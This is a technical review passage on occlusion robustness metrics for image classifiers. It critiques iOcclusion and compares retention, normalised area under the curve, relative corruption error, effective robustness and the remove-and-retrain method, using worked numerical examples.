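The DI index can reveal that a patch pushes errors towards one class, but it doesn't give a corrected measure of robustness. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett propose iOcclusion for that purpose. They want a score that changes little with the look of the occluder or the general quality of the model, and they compare accuracy on training images with accuracy on unseen test images to get it:

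iOcclusion at i% = |training accuracy − test accuracy, with i% of each image hidden| / |training accuracy − test accuracy, on clean images|

The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is ignored. Suppose a network correctly labels 100% of its training images and 90% of its test images. With 30% of each image hidden, it correctly labels 80% of the training images and 65% of the test images. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 15, so the score is 1.5.

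A higher score is meant to indicate a more robust model, even though a wide gap between training and test accuracy is usually a sign of overfitting. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett reason that when little of the image is hidden, the patch's artefacts barely affect a robust model's accuracy on its training images, so a large gap remains between that and its accuracy on unseen images. As the hidden share approaches 90%, both accuracies fall towards chance and the gap closes, and they expect it to close sooner for a less robust model. They divide the gap on occluded images by the gap on clean images so that how well the model fits its data does not affect the result.

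The method has two versions. Marcu's short paper, from a 2021 workshop but published online in November 2022, describes the earlier one, in which the "i" stands for "invariant" and the masks cover only the most important pixels. *Data Matters* (Marcu, 2023), a doctoral thesis, describes the later version, in which the "i" stands for "interplay", and gives the fullest account of the method.

### The masks

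The later version has five steps:

1. Run Grad-CAM on the training and test images to find the pixels that matter most to the network under test.
2. For each batch of images, choose with equal probability whether to hide the most important i% of the pixels or the least important i%.
3. Measure accuracy on the masked training images and on the masked test images.
4. Divide the gap between these accuracies by the gap on clean images.
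5. Repeat for other values of i and for five networks trained in the same way, then average over the networks.

Each network's masks come from its own heat map because, according to Marcu, saliency is subjective. Part of any difference between two networks' scores may therefore come from the masks. Marcu acknowledges that Grad-CAM locates objects imprecisely and works poorly with several objects of one class, but argues that the test needs only irregular shapes that no network has trained on. That argument is reasonable for the shapes, but the choice between important and unimportant pixels still depends on the heat map's accuracy.

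In the short paper, Marcu considered the exact choice of mask secondary, but results in the thesis suggest that it matters more. When the masks removed squares of an 8 by 8 grid, ordinary and MixUp networks scored close to CutMix and FMix networks at low levels of occlusion. With a 4 by 4 grid, the ordinary and MixUp networks looked less robust. Marcu explains that many small holes act more like noise than like an occluder.

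The importance of the masked pixels had an even larger effect. Ordinary networks scored far below the others when only the most important 10% of pixels were missing, but about as well as CutMix and FMix networks when the masks covered the least important pixels. Averaging the two conditions hides this difference, so reporting them separately would be more informative.

### What the ratio measures

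Some properties of iOcclusion follow from the formula alone, without any experiment. Call the number of percentage points that occlusion takes from an accuracy the "loss". If training accuracy is higher than test accuracy on clean images, then:

iOcclusion = |1 + (test loss − training loss) / clean gap|

The score therefore depends on the difference between the two losses, and only indirectly on their size. There are two simple cases:

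- If occlusion multiplies both accuracies by k, the score is k. For example, accuracies of 100% and 90% that fall to 60% and 54% give 6 / 10 = 0.6.
- If both accuracies fall by the same number of points, the score is 1, however large the fall. Accuracies of 100% and 90% that fall to 50% and 40% give 10 / 10 = 1, the same as if occlusion had done no harm at all.

As a result, the score can rank two models the wrong way round:

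| | Training accuracy, clean → occluded | Test accuracy, clean → occluded | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 100% → 95% | 95% → 85% | 10 / 5 = 2 |
| Model F | 100% → 98% | 95% → 93% | 5 / 5 = 1 |

Models E and F are equally accurate on clean images, but F is more accurate on both sets of occluded images. E still gets twice F's score because occlusion lowers its accuracy more on test images than on training images.

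The same property may explain a result that puzzled Marcu. With 10% of the pixels hidden, FMix networks had an iOcclusion of 1.57, but when the masks hid only the least important pixels, the score was 1.03. If a high score meant robustness, FMix networks would be less robust when they lost only unimportant pixels. Marcu links the result to slight overfitting and suggests that FMix networks rely more on an object's surroundings. A simpler explanation is that hiding unimportant pixels changed neither training nor test accuracy much, which would put the score close to 1.

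The formula also shows that the correction removes any fall in accuracy that is equal on the training and test sets. Suppose the straight edges of a box cause a network to answer "truck" on an extra 20% of the images in each set. Both accuracies fall by 20 points, and the subtraction removes the effect, as intended. But if a network depends on cats' ears and a box hides them equally often in both sets, the subtraction also removes the resulting errors, which a measure of occlusion robustness should count.

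Training with masks is another possible confound. CutMix and FMix networks have seen partly covered versions of their training images, so they may still recognise those images under occlusion. That would keep their training accuracy high and widen the gap, even if they were no better at recognising new occluded objects.

### Black and patterned patches

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett could not check iOcclusion against a known correct answer, so they tested whether it behaves as they think a fair measure should. One requirement was that the occluder's fill should make little difference. They computed the score with black masks and again with masks filled from CIFAR-100 images. These are the scores for CIFAR-10 networks with 30% of each image hidden, where ± gives the variation between runs:

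| Training method | Black fill | Patterned fill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.10 |
| MixUp | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.57 ± 0.18 |
| CutMix | 1.16 ± 0.09 | 1.09 ± 0.17 |
| FMix | 1.51 ± 0.04 | 1.46 ± 0.07 |

The black-fill scores from Marcu's short paper are very close to the patterned-fill scores from Marcu's thesis. In the thesis, the curves for ordinary and FMix networks also mostly overlap across levels of occlusion. The CutOcclusion scores, by contrast, shifted by several points when the fill changed.

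It is unclear which masks produced the patterned scores. The ordinary networks did well when unimportant pixels were hidden, so they should have scored well above 0.21 if half the batches had used such masks. The scores may therefore come only from masks over the most important pixels, as in the short paper.

The comparison with CutOcclusion also changes both the mask shape and the score, because CutOcclusion used a rectangle and plain accuracy, while iOcclusion used irregular masks and a ratio. Irregular masks have fewer long straight edges, so they might have reduced the effect of the fill even without the ratio. Computing both scores with both kinds of mask would separate the effect of mask shape from that of the score.

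### Typical and rare images

The measure also had to avoid rating a weak model as fragile merely because it is weak. Marcu tested this indirectly by evaluating the same networks on the typical and "tail" images of CIFAR-100 that Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang had identified.

On clean test images, ordinary networks correctly labelled 76.2% of typical images and 67.5% of tail images. Unlike the CutOcclusion scores, the iOcclusion curves for the two groups of images differed by no more than the margin of error, for both ordinary and FMix networks. Marcu considers this the right result because accuracy fell at the same rate in both groups.

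Suppose "the same rate" means that occlusion reduces every accuracy to 60% of its clean value. Occluded test accuracy would then be about 46% on typical images and 40% on tail images, and iOcclusion would be 0.6 for both. Dividing each occluded test accuracy by the clean one would also give 0.6, without any training images. The experiment is therefore evidence against comparing raw accuracies, but it doesn't show that the training set is needed.

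It also doesn't show that iOcclusion is fair to weak models in general, because the clean gap is a poor measure of a model's quality. A model with 60% training accuracy and 58% test accuracy is weak, but its gap is only 2 points. A model with accuracies of 100% and 90% is much better, but its gap is 10 points. If occlusion widens both gaps by 5 points, the weak model scores 7 / 2 = 3.5 and the strong one scores 15 / 10 = 1.5.

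### Networks trained with fixed masks

To test whether iOcclusion reduces the influence of edges, Marcu wanted a network that was robust to occlusion but sensitive to patch edges. FMix normally draws a new irregular mask each time. Marcu created a variant that draws three masks at the start of training and picks one at random for each batch. The thesis calls these networks RM, for "random masks". The short paper calls them RM3 and uses RM for networks trained with a single fixed mask.

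Marcu's thesis reports these results for CIFAR-10 with patterned patches over 30% of each image:

| Training method | DI index | CutOcclusion | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.67 ± 0.17 | 48.0% ± 0.5 | 0.21 ± 0.10 |
| MixUp | 0.98 ± 0.21 | 58.7% ± 1.0 | 0.57 ± 0.18 |
| Three fixed masks | 0.39 ± 0.05 | 60.8% ± 5.0 | 1.20 ± 0.23 |
| CutMix | 0.14 ± 0.08 | 72.6% ± 8.6 | 1.09 ± 0.17 |
| FMix | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 78.0% ± 0.5 | 1.46 ± 0.07 |

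Under CutOcclusion, the CutMix networks varied more between runs than any of the others.

CutOcclusion places the three-mask networks close to MixUp, while iOcclusion places them close to CutMix. Marcu concludes that these networks' sensitivity to edges lowers their CutOcclusion score and that iOcclusion reflects their true robustness. This assumes that training with three masks makes a network robust to occlusion in general. If it instead makes the network robust mainly to those three shapes, CutOcclusion would be more accurate.

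The DI index also gives a reason to doubt the edge explanation. Three-mask networks have less than half the DI index of MixUp networks, but nearly the same accuracy under CutOcclusion. Many of the three-mask networks' errors therefore probably have a cause other than a preference for one class.

Marcu's earlier short paper, which used black patches, reported similar results. The three-mask networks had an accuracy of 66.4% ± 6.3 and an iOcclusion of 1.45 ± 0.19, almost as high as FMix. Networks trained with one fixed mask had an accuracy of 53.5% ± 4.8 and an iOcclusion of 0.63 ± 0.29. Marcu takes the wide spread to mean that the benefit of a single mask depends heavily on which mask is used.

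The two scores rank the other four training methods in the same order on CIFAR-10, so CutOcclusion would have been enough to rank them. The scores may disagree more on other data. On CIFAR-100, Marcu found that the iOcclusion of networks trained with masks fell quickly as occlusion increased, although CutOcclusion made them look much more robust than ordinary networks.

### Networks trained on random labels

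The most extreme test used networks that had learned nothing useful about the classes. Marcu gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label and trained ordinary and FMix networks until they had memorised the training set, reaching training accuracies of 100% and 99.99% respectively. Both types of network classified about 10% of test images correctly, which is chance level.

With half of each image covered, the results were:

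| Networks | CutOcclusion | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random labels | 10.2% ± 0.3 | 14.6 ± 1.1 |
| FMix, random labels | 9.8% ± 0.2 | 47.9 ± 19.8 |
| FMix, true labels | 63.6% ± 4.5 | 82.4 ± 10.1 |

The iOcclusion values here must be percentages. With random labels the clean gap is about 90 points, and the occluded gap can't exceed 100, so the ratio can't be much above 1.1. On the scale used elsewhere, the three scores are about 0.15, 0.48 and 0.82.

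CutOcclusion doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of random-label network, because neither can do better than chance. iOcclusion gives the FMix networks a higher score. Marcu calls this a "peculiar case" but considers the higher score correct, since training with masks had made the FMix networks more robust on their training images.

Because test accuracy stays at about 10%, the score depends only on training accuracy. The formula implies that the ordinary networks still gave about 23% of their half-covered training images the memorised random label, and the FMix networks about 53%. The experiment therefore measures how well a network's memory of particular images survives occlusion, and neither kind of network would be useful for recognising new objects that are partly hidden.

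Another result in the thesis weakens the assumption behind the score. With 30% of each image hidden, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell to about 37% if they had trained on true labels, but only to 44.6% if they had trained on random ones. The 44.6% must refer to training images, since networks trained on random labels could only guess on test images. By the formula, it corresponds to an iOcclusion of about 0.38, roughly twice the score of ordinary networks trained on true labels. If the masks were comparable, then, iOcclusion would be higher for a network that had learned nothing about the classes than for one trained on true labels.

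Marcu recognises part of this problem, arguing that a network can be too robust on its training images, because one that still labels them correctly with 90% of each image hidden must be using details that usually have little to do with the class. Marcu also concludes that robustness on training images does not necessarily predict accuracy on new ones. But iOcclusion rises with training accuracy under occlusion, so a network that relies on such details can get a high score.

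### Small gaps and missing training data

Dividing by the clean gap makes the score unstable when that gap is small and undefined when it is zero. Suppose a network labels 96% of its training images and 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, a gap of 1 point. The random choice of test images alone gives the test accuracy a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. If the gap on occluded images is 3 points, the score could be anywhere from about 2 to 5.

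Ignoring the minus sign creates a smaller problem. If training accuracy falls from 100% to 40% and test accuracy from 90% to 50%, the occluded gap is −10 points and the score is 1, the same as if neither accuracy had changed. Such a large reversal is unlikely, but small ones can occur by chance under heavy occlusion, when both accuracies are close to guessing. Counting these negative gaps as positive makes the average score slightly too high.

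Many models can't be tested in this way. The evaluator needs the labelled training images, which developers of commercial models often do not release, and access to the network's internal values to run Grad-CAM. A model trained to match pictures to captions may have no training accuracy in the required sense, because its training set had no fixed list of classes.

Computing time is a lesser obstacle for small datasets. Marcu's short paper gives the extra time as under half an hour per level of occlusion, but ImageNet would take much longer.

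### The lack of a ground truth

Because no independent measurement of robustness exists to check the score against, Marcu acknowledges that fair results can't be guaranteed and recommends using iOcclusion only as a guide. Marcu also says that the central assumption, that more robust models have a wider gap under occlusion, can't be verified. Testing it would require separating the information that a mask removes from the information that it adds, which is the problem iOcclusion was meant to solve. According to Marcu, the alternatives considered would have needed even stronger assumptions.

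This is a reasonable defence of proposing an imperfect measure, but a less convincing one of the validation experiments, because several of them depend on a prior belief about which models are robust. The short paper, for instance, uses ordinary and FMix networks as references for the least and most robust models. It bases this choice partly on their iOcclusion scores and partly on an argument that FMix's scattered masks cover more of each training image than CutMix's rectangles. Agreement between later scores and that ranking is therefore weak evidence that the measure is right.

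One might also object that the model E and F example uses only one level of occlusion, whereas the reasoning behind iOcclusion concerns how the gap changes as more of the image disappears. Extending the example with more invented numbers shows how far the whole curve helps:

| Share hidden | Model E, training / test | Model E, iOcclusion | Model F, training / test | Model F, iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
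| 0% | 100% / 95% | 1 | 100% / 95% | 1 |
| 20% | 95% / 85% | 2 | 98% / 93% | 1 |
| 40% | 75% / 60% | 3 | 92% / 87% | 1 |
| 60% | 40% / 30% | 2 | 80% / 75% | 1 |
| 80% | 15% / 12% | 0.6 | 40% / 37% | 0.6 |

Model F is more accurate at every level of occlusion, but model E's score is never lower and is usually higher, so a reader who compared the heights of the score curves would wrongly choose model E. The shape of the curves is more informative. Model E's score starts to fall after 40% occlusion and model F's only after 60%, which correctly favors model F. Publishing the four accuracies behind each score would avoid the ambiguity.

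Few researchers, if any, seem to have adopted iOcclusion. The known results come from Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, and no other group appears to have published a replication or detailed criticism. More recent work on occlusion has used other scores. Gijzen and colleagues, for example, report the area under the accuracy curve, which requires only test images.

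## Correcting for accuracy on clean images

iOcclusion requires the model's training images. Other corrections need only the accuracy on test images with and without an occluder. The simplest two are subtraction and division:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − occluded accuracy

retention = occluded accuracy / clean accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of why correcting for accuracy on clean images matters. Under a distribution shift, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but they call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second. The first also retains a larger share of its original accuracy, 94% against 84%.

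The two corrections can also rank classifiers differently. Suppose occlusion reduces one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60% and another's from 40% to 20%. The second has the smaller drop, 20 points against 30, but it retains 50% of its accuracy, against 67% for the first. Comparing drops assumes that losing a point means the same at any starting accuracy. This favours models with low accuracy on clean images, because they have fewer points to lose. Comparing retention assumes that equally robust models lose the same share of their correct answers.

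Some correct answers are lucky guesses, which a model keeps even when it can see nothing. A variant of retention subtracts them:

retention above chance = (occluded accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

With two equally common classes, if accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, retention is 67% but retention above chance is 10 / 40 = 25%. With 1,000 classes, the two figures are almost identical. The right value for chance is less obvious when some classes are more common than others. If 40% of the test images show people, a network that always predicts "person" has an accuracy of 40%.

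### Do all models lose accuracy at the same rate?

Kassaw and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and training method on objects cropped from video frames and occluded by other real objects. They report that, as occlusion increases, the accuracy of every model degrades "at approximately the same rate". Four of their results follow, with the corrections added. Chance accuracy is 1 in 23, assuming the classes are equally common.

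| Model | Clean accuracy | Over half the object hidden | Absolute drop | Retention | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with MixUp | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.297 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.811 | 0.496 | 0.315 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| VGG-16 | 0.755 | 0.430 | 0.325 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| CompositionalNet | 0.667 | 0.321 | 0.346 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Swin is a vision transformer, ResNeXt-50 and VGG-16 are CNNs, and CompositionalNet is a CNN-based model designed specifically for occluded objects.

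The statement is roughly right in terms of points lost, since the drop ranges from 28.8 to 34.6 points across all 14 combinations. It is wrong in terms of retention, because Swin with MixUp keeps two thirds of its accuracy and CompositionalNet keeps less than half. But CompositionalNet looks more robust than Swin when we compare the growth in errors, because its error rate only doubles, from 33.3% to 67.9%, while Swin's almost quadruples, from 10.6% to 40.3%.

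One way to choose between these scales is to work out how much accuracy equally robust models would lose. Suppose occlusion makes 30% of the objects unrecognisable to any model, regardless of which objects the model can label when they are fully visible. Every model would then retain 70% of its accuracy. A model with 90% clean accuracy would lose 27 points, and one with 67% would lose about 20. The more accurate model should lose more points, but in the table it loses slightly fewer. On this assumption, nearly equal drops are evidence that the less accurate models are also less robust.

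Kassaw and colleagues infer that none of their models has an advantage specific to occlusion. That follows if models should be compared by how many percentage points of accuracy they lose, but not if they should be compared by the share of their clean accuracy they retain. Their data also cannot fully settle the question, because the clean and occluded images show different objects or moments, which may differ in difficulty for reasons other than occlusion.

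Retention can also mislead when clean accuracy is unusually low. On a smaller set with 184 images at each level of occlusion, a ViT's accuracy fell from 67.4% on clean images to 61.4% on occluded ones, a retention of 91%. Swin with MixUp fell from 94.0% to 77.2%, a retention of only 82%, although it labelled many more of the occluded objects correctly. On the full test set, the ViT's clean accuracy was 80.0% and its retention was only 60%.

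### Normalised area under the curve

Retention can also summarise a whole range of occlusion levels. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* divides the area under the accuracy curve by clean accuracy and calls the result NAUC, for normalised area under the curve:

NAUC = area under the accuracy curve / clean accuracy

The study hid parts of vehicle photographs with grey snow, rain streaks, vertical bars, grid squares or a solid region growing from the left. It raised the hidden share of each image from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, and ran each test once. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that accuracy never falls. However, the printed formula adds up n intervals but divides by n − 1, so with 20 intervals a flat curve would score 1.05. This is probably a mistake, and it would raise all the scores by the same proportion.

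Dividing by clean accuracy has a larger effect. The researchers compared three versions of one CLIP-type model: a zero-shot version with no extra training on the vehicles, a linear probe in which they trained only the final classification layer, and a fully fine-tuned version in which they adjusted the whole network. The last column of this table multiplies the NAUC by clean accuracy, which recovers the average accuracy across all levels of snow.

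| Version | Clean accuracy | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The fully fine-tuned model was at least as accurate as the zero-shot model at every level of snow, and over 11 points more accurate on average. Yet its NAUC was 9.5 points lower, because the formula divides the area under its accuracy curve by its clean accuracy, which is much higher. The study attributes the lower score to "the definition of robustness". The fine-tuned model is still the better choice of the two for snowy conditions.

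The linear probe is a more serious case, because its average accuracy is about the same as the zero-shot model's even though it is 28 points more accurate on clean images. With 30% of the image hidden, its accuracy is 43.1%, against 49.1% for the zero-shot model. The extra training therefore did reduce its accuracy under moderate occlusion, and the accuracy curves show this without any normalisation.

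Dividing by clean accuracy also explains why CLIPA-ViT-L had a higher average NAUC than PE-Core-ViT-B despite its lower clean accuracy. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives average accuracies of 36.2% for CLIPA-ViT-L and 39.5% for PE-Core-ViT-B, so PE-Core-ViT-B was also more accurate on average over the whole range of occlusion.

NAUC does not subtract chance accuracy either. With 18 equally common classes, guessing is right about 5.6% of the time. A model whose accuracy fell to chance as soon as anything hid the vehicle would have an NAUC of roughly 18% if its clean accuracy were 34.8%, but only 8% if its clean accuracy were 93.3%.

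Neither problem affects a comparison of models with equal clean accuracy. Two CLIP models, one with a CNN and one with a ViT, both labelled 34.8% of the clean images correctly, but the CNN model had an average NAUC of 48.4% and the ViT model 61.7%. Most of the difference came from snow and rain, where the ViT model scored about 22 points higher. Under the solid region, it scored less than 3 points higher. This is better evidence of a difference in robustness than the comparisons between models with unequal clean accuracy.

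### Relative corruption error

Some occluders are harder than others, so an average over several of them mostly reflects the ones that cause the largest losses. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, faced the same problem with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and heavy JPEG compression. Each kind of damage has five levels of severity. They compare every model with AlexNet, an early CNN:

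relative corruption error = Σ(E_s − E_clean) / Σ(A_s − A_clean), summed over severities s = 1 to 5

Here E is the error rate of the model under test and A is AlexNet's. The relative mCE is the average over the 15 kinds of damage, expressed as a percentage. A value above 100 means that the model's error rate generally rises more than AlexNet's. The ordinary mCE leaves out the clean error rates and divides the sum of the model's errors by the sum of AlexNet's.

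The two scores rank AlexNet and ResNet-50 differently on JPEG compression. AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 60.7% on compressed ones, an increase of 17.2 points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 46.7%, an increase of 22.8 points. ResNet-50 still mislabels fewer compressed images than AlexNet, so its ordinary corruption error is 77. But its relative corruption error is 132, because its error rate rises more.

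The same happens over all 15 kinds of damage. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that results on damaged images improved mostly because overall accuracy did. Not every later CNN follows this pattern. ResNeXt-50 has a relative mCE of 88.6, though its clean error rate is only one point below ResNet-50's.

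For a single kind of damage, relative corruption error is a model's average absolute drop in accuracy divided by AlexNet's drop. Because the divisor is the same for every model, the measure ranks models in the same order as the absolute drop and has the same bias in favour of weak models. AlexNet is the weakest model on clean images in their main comparison.

The reference model also determines how much each kind of damage counts. AlexNet loses relatively little accuracy to JPEG compression, so the denominator is small and the ratios are large. SqueezeNet, a small CNN, scores 229 on JPEG and 117.9 overall. JPEG alone accounts for almost half of the 17.9 points by which its overall score exceeds 100. An occlusion benchmark that used this formula would give the most weight to occluders that the reference model withstood well.

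### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use many reference models instead of one. They plot accuracy on shifted images against clean accuracy for ordinary models, fit a line, and measure how far a new model lies above or below it:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(clean accuracy)

β is the accuracy that the line predicts. A score of 3 points means that the model labels 3% more of the shifted images correctly than one would expect from its clean accuracy. This avoids deciding in advance whether equally robust models lose equal numbers of points or equal shares, because the line shows what ordinary models actually lose.

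They fit the line on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. On the logit scale, going from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large a change as going from 50% to 55%. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best linear fits. It also keeps every predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%.

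For example, fitting a line to Kassaw and colleagues' results for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, all without extra augmentation, gives w = 0.79 and b = −1.18. Swin with MixUp, which has the highest retention in the table, has a clean accuracy of 0.894, or 2.13 on the logit scale. The line predicts 0.79 × 2.13 − 1.18, which is about 0.51, or an accuracy of 62.5%. The model's actual accuracy on the heavily occluded objects is 59.7%, so its effective robustness is −2.8 points despite its high retention.

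Replacing the three CNNs with three vision transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin, also without extra augmentation) changes the comparison:

| Model | Effective robustness, CNN line | Effective robustness, transformer line |
|---|---|---|
| Swin with MixUp | −2.8 points | −1.1 points |
| ResNeXt-50 | +0.2 points | +0.1 points |
| VGG-16 | +0.1 points | −0.9 points |
| CompositionalNet | −2.7 points | −4.7 points |

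Swin with MixUp does about as well as CompositionalNet when measured against the CNN line, and clearly better when measured against the transformer line. Three models are too few to fit a reliable line, and both comparisons extend a line beyond the accuracies used to fit it. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models for their main comparison and note that the right baseline may depend on architecture as well as clean accuracy.

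A line fitted to all 14 results explains about 95% of the variation in accuracy on the heavily occluded objects, on the logit scale. No model lies more than 3.5 points from it. This supports another claim by Kassaw and colleagues, that accuracy on clean images is a good predictor of a model's relative accuracy under occlusion. It doesn't show that all the models are equally robust in an absolute sense, since a line fitted to uniformly fragile models would also give each of them a score near zero.

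A positive score also does not mean that a training method is useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is accuracy under the shift with the method minus accuracy under the shift without it. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on similar frames from a video. But among ResNet-50 models, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. These networks did better on the video frames than their clean accuracy predicted, but the training had lowered clean accuracy so much that they still did worse than ordinary networks.

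For most methods, effective robustness was close to zero. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix reached 78.6% on ImageNet, 2.5 points more than the ordinary version. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, its effective robustness was −1.1 points, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary version. CutMix made the network more accurate without making it more robust to that shift. ImageNetV2 does not test occlusion, so this result is only weak evidence of how CutMix networks handle hidden objects.

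The line relating accuracy on occluded images to accuracy on clean images may not be straight. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while more accurate models gain at least 8 points for each extra point on ImageNet. An occlusion test that keeps only the occluders that fool one network could produce a similar bend, and fitting a single straight line would then give misleading scores.

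### Models with different training data

Effective robustness is harder to interpret when the models being compared were trained on different images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They tested both groups on ImageNetV2.

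When ImageNet was the clean test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the line for ImageNet models and looked more robust, but the result reversed when the clean test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked better when the clean images came from the other group's training source, because it was less accurate on those unfamiliar images, which also lowered the accuracy that the line predicted for it.

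Shi and colleagues propose using both clean accuracies, x and y, in the prediction:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

With two clean test sets instead of one, the fitted line becomes a plane. They fitted it to models trained on ImageNet, on another collection, LAION, or on a mixture of the two. For a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, adding the second clean test set reduced the average prediction error from 9.23 points to 1.32. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to zero.

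Their result shows that, under the original score, differences in familiarity with one test set can look like differences in robustness. But a score of zero doesn't mean the LAION models have no practical advantage. If varied training data makes a model better at recognising drawings, a user with drawings to label benefits, even when accuracy on a second set of photographs predicts the improvement.

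The method also requires test images that match each model's training data, a requirement that can't be met when a developer keeps that data private. Shi and colleagues add that the training method must not change the data much beyond basic augmentation. CutMix and FMix may violate this condition in an occlusion study because they partly cover many training images.

### Whether clean accuracy still predicts accuracy under a shift

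A fitted line is useful only if clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the shifted images. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and several recent papers question how general it is.

Averaging over different kinds of image can make it look as if models with higher clean accuracy also do better on shifted images in general. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for exceptions and found groups of images, sometimes over half of the test set, on which models with higher clean accuracy did worse. A search like this will find some exceptions by chance, but the images in these groups had related content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

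Such exceptions can arise when a model relies on a shortcut, such as recognising cars by the road beneath them. This raises accuracy on ordinary photographs but lowers it when cars appear away from roads. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question whether benchmarks that show a clear line test for harmful shortcuts. Occluding the road might expose this shortcut, but occluding only the car would not.

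Poor training data can also break the link. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features, and that larger datasets do not solve the problem and may make it worse. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined a change in how labels are distributed across data sources. Over five training runs, worst-group accuracy before the shift did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it. This is weaker evidence against the link, because repeated runs of one model usually differ little in clean accuracy, and a narrow range can hide a relationship that is clear across very different models.

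None of these four papers tests occlusion specifically. The vehicle study does, and it contains a small exception to the pattern that models more accurate on clean images are also more accurate on occluded ones. Its CLIP model with a CNN was more accurate on clean images than the one with a ViT that uses larger image patches, 34.8% against 31.0%. Under rain, multiplying NAUC by clean accuracy gives the CNN an average accuracy of 11.3%, against 14.2% for the ViT. Under the solid region, the CNN was ahead, 25.1% to 23.3%. Clean accuracy therefore predicted the better model under the solid region but not under rain, and a line fitted to the average over all occluders would hide this difference.

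## Making the removed region neutral to the model

Retention, effective robustness and similar corrections adjust the score after the test. Another approach is to change the image or the network so that hiding a region removes its content and has no other effect. The obstacle is missingness bias, the skew in predictions caused by whatever fills the hidden region.

### Why no colour means "nothing here"

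Every position in a CNN's input grid must hold a number, so a removed region has to be filled with some value. Filling it with black produces a strong response where the region meets bright pixels, because many filters compare neighbouring pixels. Black is still a popular filler because its value is usually zero, which seems to mean "nothing".

A filler is inconspicuous only where it matches its surroundings, and no single colour matches a whole picture. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, from that of the pixel to its right. On a cat's fur, where neighbouring pixels have values of 120 and 124, the output is 4. If a black box starts at the second pixel, the output is −120, which indicates a sharp edge. A mid-grey box, at 127, would give only 7 here, but it would give −93 beside a bright sky at 220.

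Jain and colleagues tried filling the region with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black. Blurring the region reduced the bias in ResNet-50, but people could still roughly recognise the class of a picture blurred all over. A more natural-looking filler may therefore hide less.

The filler colour also affects some of the heat maps used to explain predictions. LIME, for example, scores regions of a picture by replacing them with a filler and recording how the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours. For ResNet-50, LIME's highest-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

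### Retraining on damaged pictures

If the filler is a problem because it is unfamiliar, one remedy is to make it familiar. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their estimated importance.
2. Replace the top t% with the average colour in both sets.
3. Train new networks of the same design from scratch on the damaged training images.
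4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images.

ROAR tests heat maps on the principle that a good map identifies the pixels whose removal reduces accuracy most. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 input values, only four of them informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only uninformative values were being removed. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the values were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

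Retraining therefore removes much of the harm done by the filler, but, as Marcu objects, it also changes the model being studied. Model A identifies cats only by their ears. If a developer retrains it on pictures with the ears hidden, it will learn to use whiskers and paws, and the weakness the test was meant to measure will disappear.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the heat map. They argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is a fair defence of ROAR as a test of heat maps, but the retrained model's accuracy still doesn't measure the original model's robustness.

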